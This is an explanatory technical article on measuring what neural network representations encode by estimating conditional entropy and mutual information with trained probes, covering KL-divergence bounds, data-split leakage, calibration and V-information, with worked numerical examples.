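# Measuring what neural representations encode by estimating conditional entropy with trained networks

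## Entropy, probes and the question of what a representation contains

A neural network that processes text turns each word into a vector of numbers and rewrites that vector layer by layer. Researchers often want to know whether these vectors encode a property that a person can name, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement. A common method is to train a second, usually much smaller network to predict the property from the vector. The second network's average log loss estimates the conditional entropy of the property given the vector, a quantity from information theory. This in turn gives an estimate of how much information the vector holds about the property.

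The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". Suppose a language model reads one of these sentences, and someone copies out only the vector for "love" at the tenth layer. How much information does that vector contain about the word's part of speech? The information can be partial, even though a tag is either right or wrong. A vector can make "noun" more likely without making it certain, and across thousands of words, the vectors can determine the part of speech in some cases but not in others.

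Accuracy, the share of words that the second network tags correctly, is an obvious but poor scale for the answer, partly because it depends heavily on how common each tag is. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) recovers parts of speech from a language model's activations after a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses each vector through a few active features) has processed them. From earlier to later layers, accuracy stayed flat at 0.87, 0.88 and 0.87, while macro F1, which gives rare tags the same weight as common ones, rose from 0.77 to 0.79 to 0.81. Whether the later layers do better therefore depends on the score, and neither score measures an amount of information.

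*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes a more extreme case, in which the label is always 0. A network can predict this label perfectly from any vector, even though the vector contains no information about it.

Accuracy can also miss information that a vector contains. Suppose three quarters of the words in a text are nouns and the rest are verbs, and the vector is a single bit. Half the time the bit is 1, and the word is certainly a noun. The other half it is 0, and noun and verb are equally likely. The bit carries information about the word, but using it doesn't improve accuracy. Always guessing "noun" is right 75% of the time, and no strategy that uses the bit does better, because when the bit is 0 any guess is right only half the time.

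### Entropy and mutual information

A representation, R, is the vector of activations that a model computes from an input at a given layer and position. It is a deterministic function of the input (*Conditional probing*, 2021), so R varies only because the input sentences vary. The property, Y, is the labelled variable of interest, here the part of speech.

The entropy of Y measures how uncertain someone is about Y before seeing anything:

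H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and p(y) is the probability of each. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one value is certain. It is largest when all values are equally likely, in which case it equals the log of the number of values. If half of all words were nouns, a quarter verbs, an eighth adjectives and an eighth adverbs, the entropy would be 1.75 bits. This is the average number of yes-or-no questions a person would need to identify a word's tag if they asked "is it a noun?", then "is it a verb?", then "is it an adjective?", and stopped once they knew the tag.

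Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows R and draws the best possible conclusions from it:

H(Y|R) = E[−log p(Y|R)]

Here p(y|r) is the true probability of the value y among inputs whose representation is r, and E is the average over all pairs of representation and label. The average matters because a particular value of R can increase uncertainty about the label. In the single-bit example, the entropy of the tag starts at 0.811 bits. It rises to 1 bit when R is 0 and falls to 0 bits when R is 1, and the conditional entropy is the mean of these two values, 0.5 bits.

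Mutual information is the reduction:

I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

In the example this comes to 0.311 bits, which is the information that accuracy missed. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when R and Y are independent. It also gives the constant label its proper score of zero, since a label with no entropy has none to lose. *Internal Planning in Language Models* sets beside that label another one, which copies a variable X half the time and is 0 otherwise. A network that sees X predicts this second label badly, though X has about 1.66 bits of information about it. (The figure holds if X takes ten equally likely non-zero values. The paper draws X from a continuous range, and there the mutual information would be infinite.)

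Mutual information in bits is hard to compare across properties, because its maximum is higher for properties with more entropy. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore also divides it by H(Y), which gives the share of the original uncertainty that the representation resolves. For the single bit, the share is 38%.

### What the loss of a probe measures

All of this requires the true probabilities p(y|r), which nobody has for a real model. A probe approximates them, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) treats it explicitly this way. The probe is a predictor q that takes R as input and outputs a probability for each value of Y, while the model under study stays frozen. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to get one score per value, as *A Unifying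 Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A probe can also be a deeper network.

Training pushes down the probe's cross-entropy, or log loss, whose expected value is

L(q) = E[−log q(Y|R)]

This is the formula for conditional entropy with q in place of p. A probe that gives the true label a probability of 1 has no loss on that example. At a probability of one half the loss is 1 bit, and at one quarter it is 2 bits.

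How far L(q) lies from the conditional entropy depends on how far q lies from p, and the measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler introduced it for the problem of telling statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. For two distributions over the same values it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

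Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If p is a fair coin and q a coin that always lands heads, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, while KL(q ‖ p) is 1 bit. In probing, the true distribution comes first, so a probe that gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs has an infinite loss, however good its other predictions are.

The link between the loss and the entropy takes one line of algebra. For any single pair of r and y,

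−log q(y|r) = −log p(y|r) + log [p(y|r) / q(y|r)]

since the two terms in p cancel. Now average both sides over all pairs. The left side becomes the expected loss. The first term on the right becomes H(Y|R), by definition. The last term, averaged over y for a fixed r, is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the probe's distribution at that r. The result is

L(q) = H(Y|R) + E[KL(p(·|R) ‖ q(·|R))]

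A probe's loss is the conditional entropy plus a penalty, KL(p ‖ q), for the difference between the probe's probabilities q and the true probabilities p. The penalty cannot be negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x. Substituting q(y)/p(y) for x and averaging over p gives −KL(p ‖ q) ≤ Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0. The penalty is zero only when q matches p.

So L(q) is an upper bound on H(Y|R), and H(Y) − L(q) is a lower bound on the mutual information. These bounds hold for the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs. The average loss over a finite sample can be above or below that expected loss.

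Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded from this, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that researchers should choose the probe with the lowest expected loss, however complicated it is. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the representation held. That worry does not apply when the goal is to estimate mutual information, because every valid probe errs in the same direction and the one with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether mutual information is the right goal.

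### A worked example

Let Y be a fair binary label, such as whether a statement is true, in a set with equal numbers of true and false statements. Let R be a single bit that agrees with Y 90% of the time, whichever value Y has. Before anyone sees R, the uncertainty is H(Y) = 1 bit. Afterwards it is

H(Y|R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A bit that is right nine times in ten carries only a little over half of the information, because nobody can tell from R alone which tenth of the cases are wrong.

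Now train a probe on R, and suppose it comes out slightly too cautious: it gives a probability of 80% to the value that R indicates, where the true figure is 90%. Its expected loss is

L(q) = −0.9 log₂ 0.8 − 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.290 + 0.232 = 0.522 bits

The estimate of the mutual information is then 1 − 0.522 = 0.478 bits, which is 0.053 bits too low. This error equals the KL divergence, 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.2) = 0.153 − 0.100 = 0.053 bits.

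The same calculation for other probes shows how unevenly the penalty grows.

| Probability given to the value R indicates | Accuracy | Loss (bits) | KL penalty (bits) | Estimated information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.000 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.522 | 0.053 | 0.478 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 1.329 | 0.860 | −0.329 |

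The probe in the top row ignores R, and its penalty, the KL divergence, is exactly the mutual information. The same is true of any probe that always outputs the overall label frequencies, because its loss is H(Y). The other four probes make identical predictions and differ only in confidence. The most overconfident one gives a negative estimate of the mutual information, which cannot actually be negative. Overconfidence raises the loss far more than excessive caution does here, because one prediction in ten is wrong and each wrong prediction made with 99.99% confidence has a loss of more than 13 bits.

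With real models, the loss alone doesn't separate the KL penalty from the conditional entropy. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information about parts of speech was in the vectors of multilingual BERT, a language model from the late 2010s. For English, with 16 tags, the entropy of the tags was 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the vectors held at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags, or 94% of their entropy. The loss was 0.10 bits for Czech and 0.76 for Marathi. BERT may have represented Marathi grammar worse, but the Marathi probe also had only 2,997 words to learn from, compared with about 1.17 million for the Czech probe. A poorly trained probe has a larger KL penalty, so the difference in loss could come partly or wholly from the probes.

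### The data-processing inequality

One theorem limits what any such measurement can find. The data-processing inequality states that for any function f,

I(f(R);Y) ≤ I(R;Y)

No computation on R can add information about Y, because anyone who can predict Y from f(R) can do at least as well from R by computing f(R) first.

A representation is a function of the input, so it cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the whole sentence does. The information at one position can still grow through the layers. The vector for "love" may reflect little more than the word itself at the first layer, but by the tenth it has drawn on the neighbouring words in the input.

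Pimentel and colleagues pointed out an awkward consequence of the inequality. If no two words in context ever produce exactly the same vector, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, then the original sentence can in principle be recovered from each vector. Applying the inequality in both directions then shows that the representation and the sentence have exactly the same mutual information with the part of speech, however well or badly the model has organised that information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the point with intercepted messages in cipher, which are highly informative about the enemy's plans by Shannon's measure because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To address this, they define V-information, which counts only the information that a limited set of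 predictors can use.

The entropy of the tags is easy to estimate by counting how often each one occurs, but counting fails for H(Y|R). A vector of thousands of real numbers almost never occurs twice, so each observed vector has only one label. Counting would therefore put every conditional probability at 0 or 1 and the conditional entropy at zero, even if the labels were assigned at random.

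## How the estimate is made, step by step

A trained probe avoids the problem with counting because it learns from one set of vectors and then predicts the labels of another set. If the labels were random, nothing the probe had learned would help with the second set, and its expected loss there could not fall below H(Y). Most of the precautions in the procedure keep the second set unseen until the test.

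1. Run the frozen model on a collection of texts. At a chosen layer and position, record each vector R together with its label Y.
2. Divide the collection into training, validation and test data. Assign whole documents (or whole questions, or whatever unit the data came in), never single tokens.
3. Train a probe q on the training data by minimising its average log loss.
4. Repeat step 3 with other settings, and keep the probe with the lowest log loss on the validation data.
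5. Use the validation data to rescale the probe's probabilities so that they match observed frequencies.
6. Compute the average log loss on the test data. This is the estimate of H(Y|R).
7. Estimate H(Y) for the same test data, from label frequencies or from a predictor that receives no input.
8. Subtract the result of step 6 from that of step 7. The difference is the estimate of I(R;Y).

### Recording the vectors

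Each label must be paired with exactly one vector, but BERT often splits a word into several pieces, each with its own vector. Pimentel and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors of a word's pieces and paired the average with the word's tag.

The vectors used to train a probe must also be computed in the same way as the vectors it is later applied to. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which looks for unsupported claims in generated text, uses 16-bit precision for both fitting and applying a probe, because a mismatch shifted the vectors and lowered the scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on errors in financial question answering, requires that extracting the vectors twice from the same inputs give the same result. Software can also change the vectors without warning. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026), the library applied a final normalisation before returning the last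 layer's vectors, and their average length fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28. Rescaling alone removes no information, but it can affect how well a probe trains.

### Splitting by source

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a language model tends to give them related vectors. If tokens from one document fall on both sides of the train-test split, the probe can match test vectors to similar training vectors and reproduce their labels. For example, suppose R contains no information about a fair binary label, so a probe without this leakage has a loss of 1 bit at best. If one test vector in five has a near-copy in the training data with the same label, a probe that memorises the copies has almost no loss on those vectors and, at best, 1 bit on the others. Its average loss is then about 0.8 bits, and subtracting this from the label's entropy of 1 bit gives an estimate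 of about 0.2 bits, when the true value is 0.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a leak between training and test data. As a control, the study included two models fine-tuned on random portions of irrelevant data. A probe should have been unable to tell them apart, but its AUROC was close to 1. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Identical or nearly identical vectors were in both the training and the test data, and keeping each cluster of duplicates within one of the two sets removed the leak.

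Subtler overlaps between training and test data can raise scores too. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers to each question and kept all ten on the same side of the split. They warn that splitting by answer tests a detector of false answers on questions it saw in training, which can inflate its score. The inflation is sometimes small. *Confidently Wrong* had 1,138 questions about 278 documents, yet splitting by question rather than by document added at most 0.03 to the AUROC. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouped and ungrouped splits agreed to within 0.003 for all five models. Grouping takes little effort, so there is no good reason to skip it and assume the inflation will be small.

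Leakage between training and test data can lower a probe's accuracy as well as raise it. Yen trained probes on a dataset that contains each example in two versions, one with a passage that conflicts with the model's own knowledge and one with a passage that doesn't. A random split by row often put one version in the training data and the other, almost identical but with the opposite label, in the test data. Accuracy at layer 8 was then 0.244, far worse than guessing. When both versions were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56.

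The choice of data split can also reverse a comparison between layers. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) used the layers of GPT2-XL, an older language model, to predict brain activity in people reading. Shuffled splits divided neighbouring samples from the same passage between the training and test data, while contiguous splits kept them together. Across layers, the scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another, so the layers that scored best under one method tended to score worst under the other.

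The same grouping should apply to everything the researcher fits to the data. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) splits the data by question for calibration and threshold selection as well as for probing, because answer formats and cues about difficulty can leak between splits even when the generated text differs. Sharma and colleagues likewise computed the scaling of their vectors from training responses only.

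### Choosing settings and testing once

A probe has settings that training doesn't determine, such as the number and size of its layers. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with randomly drawn settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and reported its loss on the test data. If they had picked the probe with the lowest test loss, the reported loss would have been too low on average, because the lowest of 50 measured losses is likely to be low partly by chance.

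*Grounding Probes* measured how much this matters. It compared 84 combinations of a model and a probe setting on 2,700 test responses. It chose the best combination on a random half of the responses, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 400 times. Choosing and scoring on the same data inflated the AUROC by a negligible 0.002. But that test set was fairly large, and chance can inflate the score much more on a small one, such as the 412-word Marathi test set of Pimentel and colleagues.

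If a study reports only the best layer, the choice of layer is also a setting and should be made without the test data. A study that reports every layer makes no such choice, so it can evaluate all of them on the test data.

### The entropy without the representation

Estimating H(Y) doesn't require a network when the label has a few common values. Pimentel and colleagues used the plug-in estimate, which replaces the true probabilities in the entropy formula with observed frequencies.

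*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) instead trains a second model with an empty string in place of every input, so it can learn only how common each label is. The paper then averages each model's loss over the same held-out examples. The advantage is that an unusual mix of labels in the test data affects both terms of the subtraction. The two methods give nearly the same answer when labels are plentiful and the training and test data come from the same distribution.

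With artificial data, a researcher can sometimes calculate the entropy exactly. Huang and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes and measured how much a vision model's vectors revealed about which shapes had which colours. Every possible scene was equally likely, so the entropy was the log of the number of scenes, which was 39.9 bits for the test images. The entropy must be calculated for the test data because it can differ from that of the training data. Here, the training data had 522 combinations of colours and shapes and the test data had only 131, so the entropy of the combination was 9.0 bits in the training data and 7.0 bits in the test data. Subtracting the test loss from the training entropy would therefore overestimate the information by 2 bits.

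### Why calibration matters

As the table of probes in the previous section shows, overconfidence can ruin an estimate without changing accuracy. Suppose that the probe that is right 90% of the time on the fair binary label always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its loss is

L(q) = −0.9 log₂ 0.999 − 0.1 log₂ 0.001 = 0.001 + 0.997 = 0.998 bits

The estimated information is 0.002 bits, although the probe's answers alone carry 0.531 bits.

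A probe is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies: among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, the label should be correct in 80%. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build on a known decomposition of the loss. Write q(R) for the probe's output and c for the actual frequencies of the labels among cases with that same output. Then

L(q) = H(Y|q(R)) + E[KL(c ‖ q(R))]

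The first term is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who sees only the probe's output and knows how to interpret it. The second is the calibration error. In the example, they are 0.469 and 0.529 bits. The KL penalty from the previous section is therefore the sum of the calibration error and H(Y|q(R)) − H(Y|R), the information about Y that the probe lost between R and its output. Rescaling the output can remove only the calibration error.

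The usual remedy is temperature scaling. It raises every probability to the same power β and then divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

q_β(y|r) = q(y|r)^β / Σ q(y′|r)^β

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. A value of β below 1 makes the probe more cautious. For a neural probe, this amounts to dividing its final scores by a temperature of 1/β. The researcher chooses the β that minimises log loss on the validation data. In the example, the odds of 999 to 1 should be 9 to 1, so β is ln 9 / ln 999, or about 0.318. The loss drops to 0.469 bits and the estimate rises to the correct 0.531 bits, while the probe's answers and its accuracy stay exactly the same.

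Rescaling the probe's outputs doesn't create information. The rescaled probe is just another probe, so its expected loss is still an upper bound on H(Y|R). For a binary label, temperature scaling also keeps cases in the same order when ranked by predicted probability, and *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that any improvement in expected log loss must then come from reducing calibration error.

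β has to come from validation data because overconfidence may not show up on the training data. An overfitted probe is almost always right on examples it has memorised, so its confidence looks justified there. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) reserves every fifth row of its validation data for fitting temperatures and never uses those rows for training or reported results. Such sets are usually small, so *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, recommends simple corrections that have little capacity to overfit.

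Long training is a common source of overconfidence. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, the estimated information was at its lowest for every model, but accuracy was only slightly below its peak, so tracking accuracy alone would have barely revealed the problem.

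Stopping when the validation loss is lowest helps, but Berta and colleagues showed that it is a compromise, because a probe can keep getting better at separating the labels after its calibration has begun to worsen. They suggest choosing the stopping point by the validation loss *after* temperature scaling. This gave lower test losses for image classifiers and for most of the larger tabular datasets they tried, but results on small datasets were noisier. Their method makes sense for getting the tightest bound on H(Y|R) whenever the validation set is large enough.

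A single temperature can't correct every calibration error. Berta and colleagues note that when some labels are much more common than others, the correction may also need a constant that shifts the scores. A single temperature also falls short when a probe is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Suppose a probe always gives its answer 95% probability, but is right 99% of the time on one half of the data and 80% on the other. The best single temperature changes the probability to 89.5%, with a loss of 0.485 bits, whereas correcting each half separately would reduce the loss to 0.401 bits. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* fits separate temperatures for different types of question. In probing, this is legitimate only if the type can be determined from R. Otherwise the correction uses information from outside the representation, and the result no longer estimates H(Y|R).

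### Properties with many parts

A picture in the data of Huang and colleagues could contain any of 64 coloured shapes, so its label is a list of 64 yes-or-no values. A single classifier would need an output for each possible list, and it would hardly ever see the same list twice. The chain rule of entropy divides the task:

H(Y₁,…,Yₖ|R) = Σ H(Yᵢ|Y₁,…,Yᵢ₋₁,R)

The sum runs from i = 1 to k. The uncertainty about the whole list is the uncertainty about its first part, plus the uncertainty about the second given the first, and so on. Each term concerns one label with few values, which an ordinary classifier can handle.

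Shalev, Painsky and Ben-Gal (2020), in *Neural Joint Entropy Estimation*, made this into an estimator. In the notation used here, the conditional version runs as follows:

1. Set the total to zero.
2. For each i from 1 to k, train a classifier to predict Yᵢ from R and the true values of Y₁,…,Yᵢ₋₁, by minimising log loss.
3. Add the classifier's average loss to the total.
4. Return the total as the estimate of H(Y₁,…,Yₖ|R).

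Running the same procedure without R estimates H(Y₁,…,Yₖ). The first term, H(Y₁), has no earlier parts to condition on, so it comes from a standard entropy estimator. The difference between the two totals estimates the mutual information. The classifiers don't depend on one another, so they can train in parallel. Shalev and colleagues also tried a single recurrent network that reads the parts in sequence, and it performed about as well.

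As written, the algorithm minimises each loss on a sample and reports the loss on that same sample. If the network is flexible and data is limited, the reported loss will be too low because the network partly memorises the sample. A probing study should compute the losses in step 3 on test data, as with any other probe.

Each classifier must receive the earlier parts. Two fair binary labels that are always equal have a joint entropy of 1 bit. If a representation reveals nothing about either label, two separate classifiers would each have a loss of 1 bit, and subtracting their sum from the joint entropy would give −1 bit of information. Huang and colleagues tested the difference on real vectors. Withholding the earlier labels from their probes raised the total test loss from 22.0 to 27.3 bits and cut the estimated information from 17.9 to 12.6 bits.

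Shalev and colleagues proved that the estimator is strongly consistent, meaning it converges to the true value with probability one. Neural networks can approximate any conditional distribution, so for any error ε there is a network whose expected loss is within ε/2 of the conditional entropy. With enough samples, the average loss is also within ε/2 of the expected loss, for all settings of the network's weights at once. Each term is then off by at most ε, and the sum of k terms by at most kε. The proof assumes that the loss on any single example has an upper limit and that the weights are bounded.

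This result is reassuring but weak, because it doesn't establish how many samples are enough or whether training will find the right network. The guarantee also depends on the network's flexibility, and Shalev and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other classifiers. A linear probe's estimate, for instance, can stay well above H(Y|R) however much data the probe is trained on.

The chain rule also helps with a single label that has many possible values, such as the identity of the next word. Each of 100,000 values can be written as 17 binary digits, and each digit can be treated as a part. Shalev and colleagues tested this on simulated variables, most with 100,000 possible values. Their estimator had the lowest error of the methods compared whenever the sample contained 1,000 observations or fewer.

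### Continuous properties

Some properties are quantities, such as the height of a person whom a text describes. The probe then outputs a probability density instead of a list of probabilities. A simple version outputs a mean μ(r) and a standard deviation σ(r) for each vector, which define a normal distribution. Its loss on one example, in nats, is

−ln q(y|r) = ½ ln(2πσ(r)²) + (y − μ(r))² / (2σ(r)²)

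An ordinary regression probe outputs only a mean, so computing its log loss requires adding a width to the predicted distribution. A narrow width is like high confidence in a classifier. If the width is too narrow, the loss grows quickly as the prediction error increases.

The entropy of a continuous variable is its differential entropy, h(Y) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy. *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks* (Pichler, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity as before, in which the expected loss equals the differential entropy plus a KL divergence. The number has a different meaning here, because a density can exceed 1, which makes its log positive and can make the entropy negative.

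Suppose that heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and that knowing R narrows this to 0.05 metres. The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which gives −1.27 bits before R is known and −2.27 bits after. In centimetres, the same two entropies are 5.37 and 4.37 bits. Because these values change with the unit and can be negative, neither entropy can be read on its own as an amount of uncertainty. The difference between them is the mutual information. It is 1 bit in both units, because halving the standard deviation of a normal distribution always lowers its entropy by exactly 1 bit.

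Scale has a large effect on entropy in high dimensions. Pichler and colleagues tested their estimator on 64-dimensional normal data while repeatedly halving the variance. Each halving lowers the true entropy by 32 bits, though the shape of the distribution stays the same.

A normal distribution is a poor choice when the possible values form several clusters. If a text could describe either a child or an adult, a single bell curve will put much of its probability on heights in between. Pichler and colleagues therefore use a weighted mixture of normal distributions. A network computes the weights, centres and widths from the conditioning variable. They estimate h(Y) with a similar mixture that has no input. Both terms of the subtraction then contain modelling error, so the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information. The same is true of the joint estimator of Shalev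 and colleagues when networks estimate both totals.

A cruder alternative is to sort the values into bins, which turns the problem back into classification. Binning can only discard information about the original quantity, and very wide bins discard most of it. Very narrow bins leave too few examples in each for the probe to learn from. Shalev and colleagues used binning on pairs of 20-dimensional normal vectors whose mutual information they knew. Their best estimates were 2.2 nats for a true value of 2, 9.6 for 10, and 17.8 for 20. They also applied a reversible cubic transformation to one of the vectors, which changes its differential entropy but not the mutual information, and the estimates stayed the same.

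Bins prevent a problem that can occur with densities. If the data give heights in whole centimetres, a flexible density can place an ever narrower spike on each whole number, and its loss will fall without limit, even on test data. Setting a minimum width for the spikes, no smaller than the precision of the measurements, also prevents this.

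## Limiting the predictor: V-information

More data and better training bring a probe's loss closer to the conditional entropy H(Y|R). A probe that reached it would give the exact mutual information, but this would be of little use for comparing representations because it is the same for nearly all of them. V-information can differ between representations because it counts only the information that a limited set of predictors can use.

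### Why mutual information cannot tell representations apart

The reason is the theorem of Pimentel and colleagues from the first section. Let S be a sentence together with the position of one word in it, and let φ be the function that turns S into the vector R. Assume that φ gives distinct inputs distinct vectors. Then it has an inverse φ⁻¹, and the proof takes one line:

I(S;Y) ≥ I(φ(S);Y) ≥ I(φ⁻¹(φ(S));Y) = I(S;Y)

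The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal and I(R;Y) = I(S;Y).

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. Some weights give the two prompts different vectors, so the distance isn't zero everywhere, and randomly drawn initial weights make it nonzero with probability one. Training preserves this result because a step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any. In tests on six models, about 5 billion comparisons between prompts found no identical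 vectors.

The proofs ignore the finite precision with which computers store vectors. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no identical vectors in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits, but the hardest pairs of prompts became harder to separate as contexts grew longer and rounding became coarser. Also, a vector in a left-to-right model reflects only the text up to its position. In "love is blind", the vector for "love" does not depend on the words that follow, so under the theorem it is equivalent to the text so far, not to the whole sentence.

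With those qualifications, comparing representations by mutual information is pointless, because every layer that keeps inputs distinct has the same mutual information with the part of speech. A model with random weights has as much as a trained one, since the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers models before training. *Conditional probing* gives a more extreme example, a table that assigns each sentence an arbitrary unique integer. These integers have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's representations of the sentences.

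Extracting the information can still be difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt one position at a time by trying candidate tokens until the resulting vector matches. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds each, but it needed the vectors at every position. The last vector alone also determines the prompt, but they left an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the problem has a single correct answer, which is difficult to compute efficiently. *Before the Choice* (2026) accordingly studies how a model represents, organises and possibly uses information that was already in the input.

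### Strong probes against simple ones

The theorem changes the dispute over whether probes should be strong or simple. Pimentel and colleagues saw no real distinction between a probe that reveals structure and one that merely learns the task, because a probe can learn to predict Y from R only if R contains information about Y.

Pimentel and colleagues also gave reasons to distrust simplicity as a standard for probes. Counting layers is a poor way to limit a probe, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any function over a bounded range of inputs if the layer is wide enough. Penalising probes that memorise is also questionable, since knowing a language involves memorising a lot of vocabulary. Simple probes can also give different results from stronger ones. For ELMo, a language model from 2018, a probe with one hidden layer tagged words no better from the second contextual layer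 than from the input layer, but a linear probe's performance differed between the two. They took the linear result as a sign that ELMo had perhaps made the information more accessible.

They are right if the question is whether the information is present. But their own theorem settles that question before anyone trains a probe, and the answer is the same for every representation that keeps inputs distinct. They accepted this consequence and concluded that researchers could use a perfect probe to learn about language but not about the representation.

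Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect. A BERT vector determines which word it belongs to, so it can't contain less information about the tag than a vector that is the same for that word in every context. Yet in Turkish the probe on BERT had a loss of 0.36 bits, while the probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, had a loss of 0.23 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attributed such reversals to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. They urged the field to define "ease of extraction" and cited the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt to do so.

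### V-entropy and its properties

Xu and colleagues start from a predictive family, V, which is the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor q outputs a probability distribution over Y, either from a vector r or from a null input, written ∅, which stands for knowing nothing about R. The V-entropies are the lowest expected losses that the family allows with and without the representation:

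H_V(Y|R) = inf E[−log q(Y|R)]

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log q(Y|∅)]

Both infima run over all q in V. An infimum is a minimum that the predictors may approach without reaching. V-information is the difference:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

This changes what counts as an error. A trained probe's expected loss is

L(q) = H(Y|R) + [H_V(Y|R) − H(Y|R)] + [L(q) − H_V(Y|R)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which comes from the limits of the family. The second is the estimation gap, which comes from finite data and imperfect training. Both are errors in an estimate of H(Y|R). When the target is H_V(Y|R), the approximation gap is part of the quantity being measured, and Xu and colleagues proved that the remaining error shrinks with more data, at a rate that depends on the complexity of the family.

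A family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If any predictor in V can output a distribution P, then V must contain a predictor that outputs P for every vector and for the null input. This lets the observer ignore R. Linear classifiers with a constant term satisfy the condition, because setting the weights to zero leaves only the constant.

If the classifier has no constant term, the measure can be too low or too high. Suppose that Y is 1 in 75% of cases, and that R is +1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of Y. The classifier must give Y = 1 the same probability when R is +1 as it gives Y = 0 when R is −1. The best it can do is output 50% every time, for a loss of 1 bit. Subtracting that from the label's entropy of 0.811 bits gives −0.189 bits of information. Now let R always be 1, and let a vector of zeros serve as the null input. The classifier can output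 75% given R but only 50% given the null input, so R seems to provide 0.189 bits even though it never varies.

With optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, because the family always includes a predictor that ignores R and has a loss no higher than H_V(Y). It is also zero when R and Y are independent. A predictor outputs one distribution for each value r, and when Y is independent of R, no distribution from the family can have a lower expected loss than H_V(Y).

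Enlarging the family of predictors never raises V-entropy, because the infimum then runs over more predictors. It can lower V-information, however, because H_V(Y) may fall by more than the conditional V-entropy does. This cannot happen with classifiers that end in a softmax with a free constant for each label. They can match any label frequencies, so H_V(Y) already equals H(Y), and enlarging the family can only raise V-information or leave it unchanged.

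V-information is written with an arrow, I_V(R→Y), because, unlike mutual information, it is not symmetric. For example, modern cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. If h is such a function and V contains every polynomial-time predictor, then I_V(X→h(X)) is far larger than I_V(h(X)→X).

### How computation creates V-information

V-information also violates the data-processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage, using encrypted messages as an example. If V is a set of ordinary text classifiers, the ciphertext has almost no V-information about a message's topic. Decryption is a deterministic function, so it adds no Shannon information, but it raises the V-information from almost zero to whatever the classifiers can get from readable text.

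They observed a similar effect in videos of moving digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information could not be used to recover the order of the frames. V-information, with an image-predicting network as the family, was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

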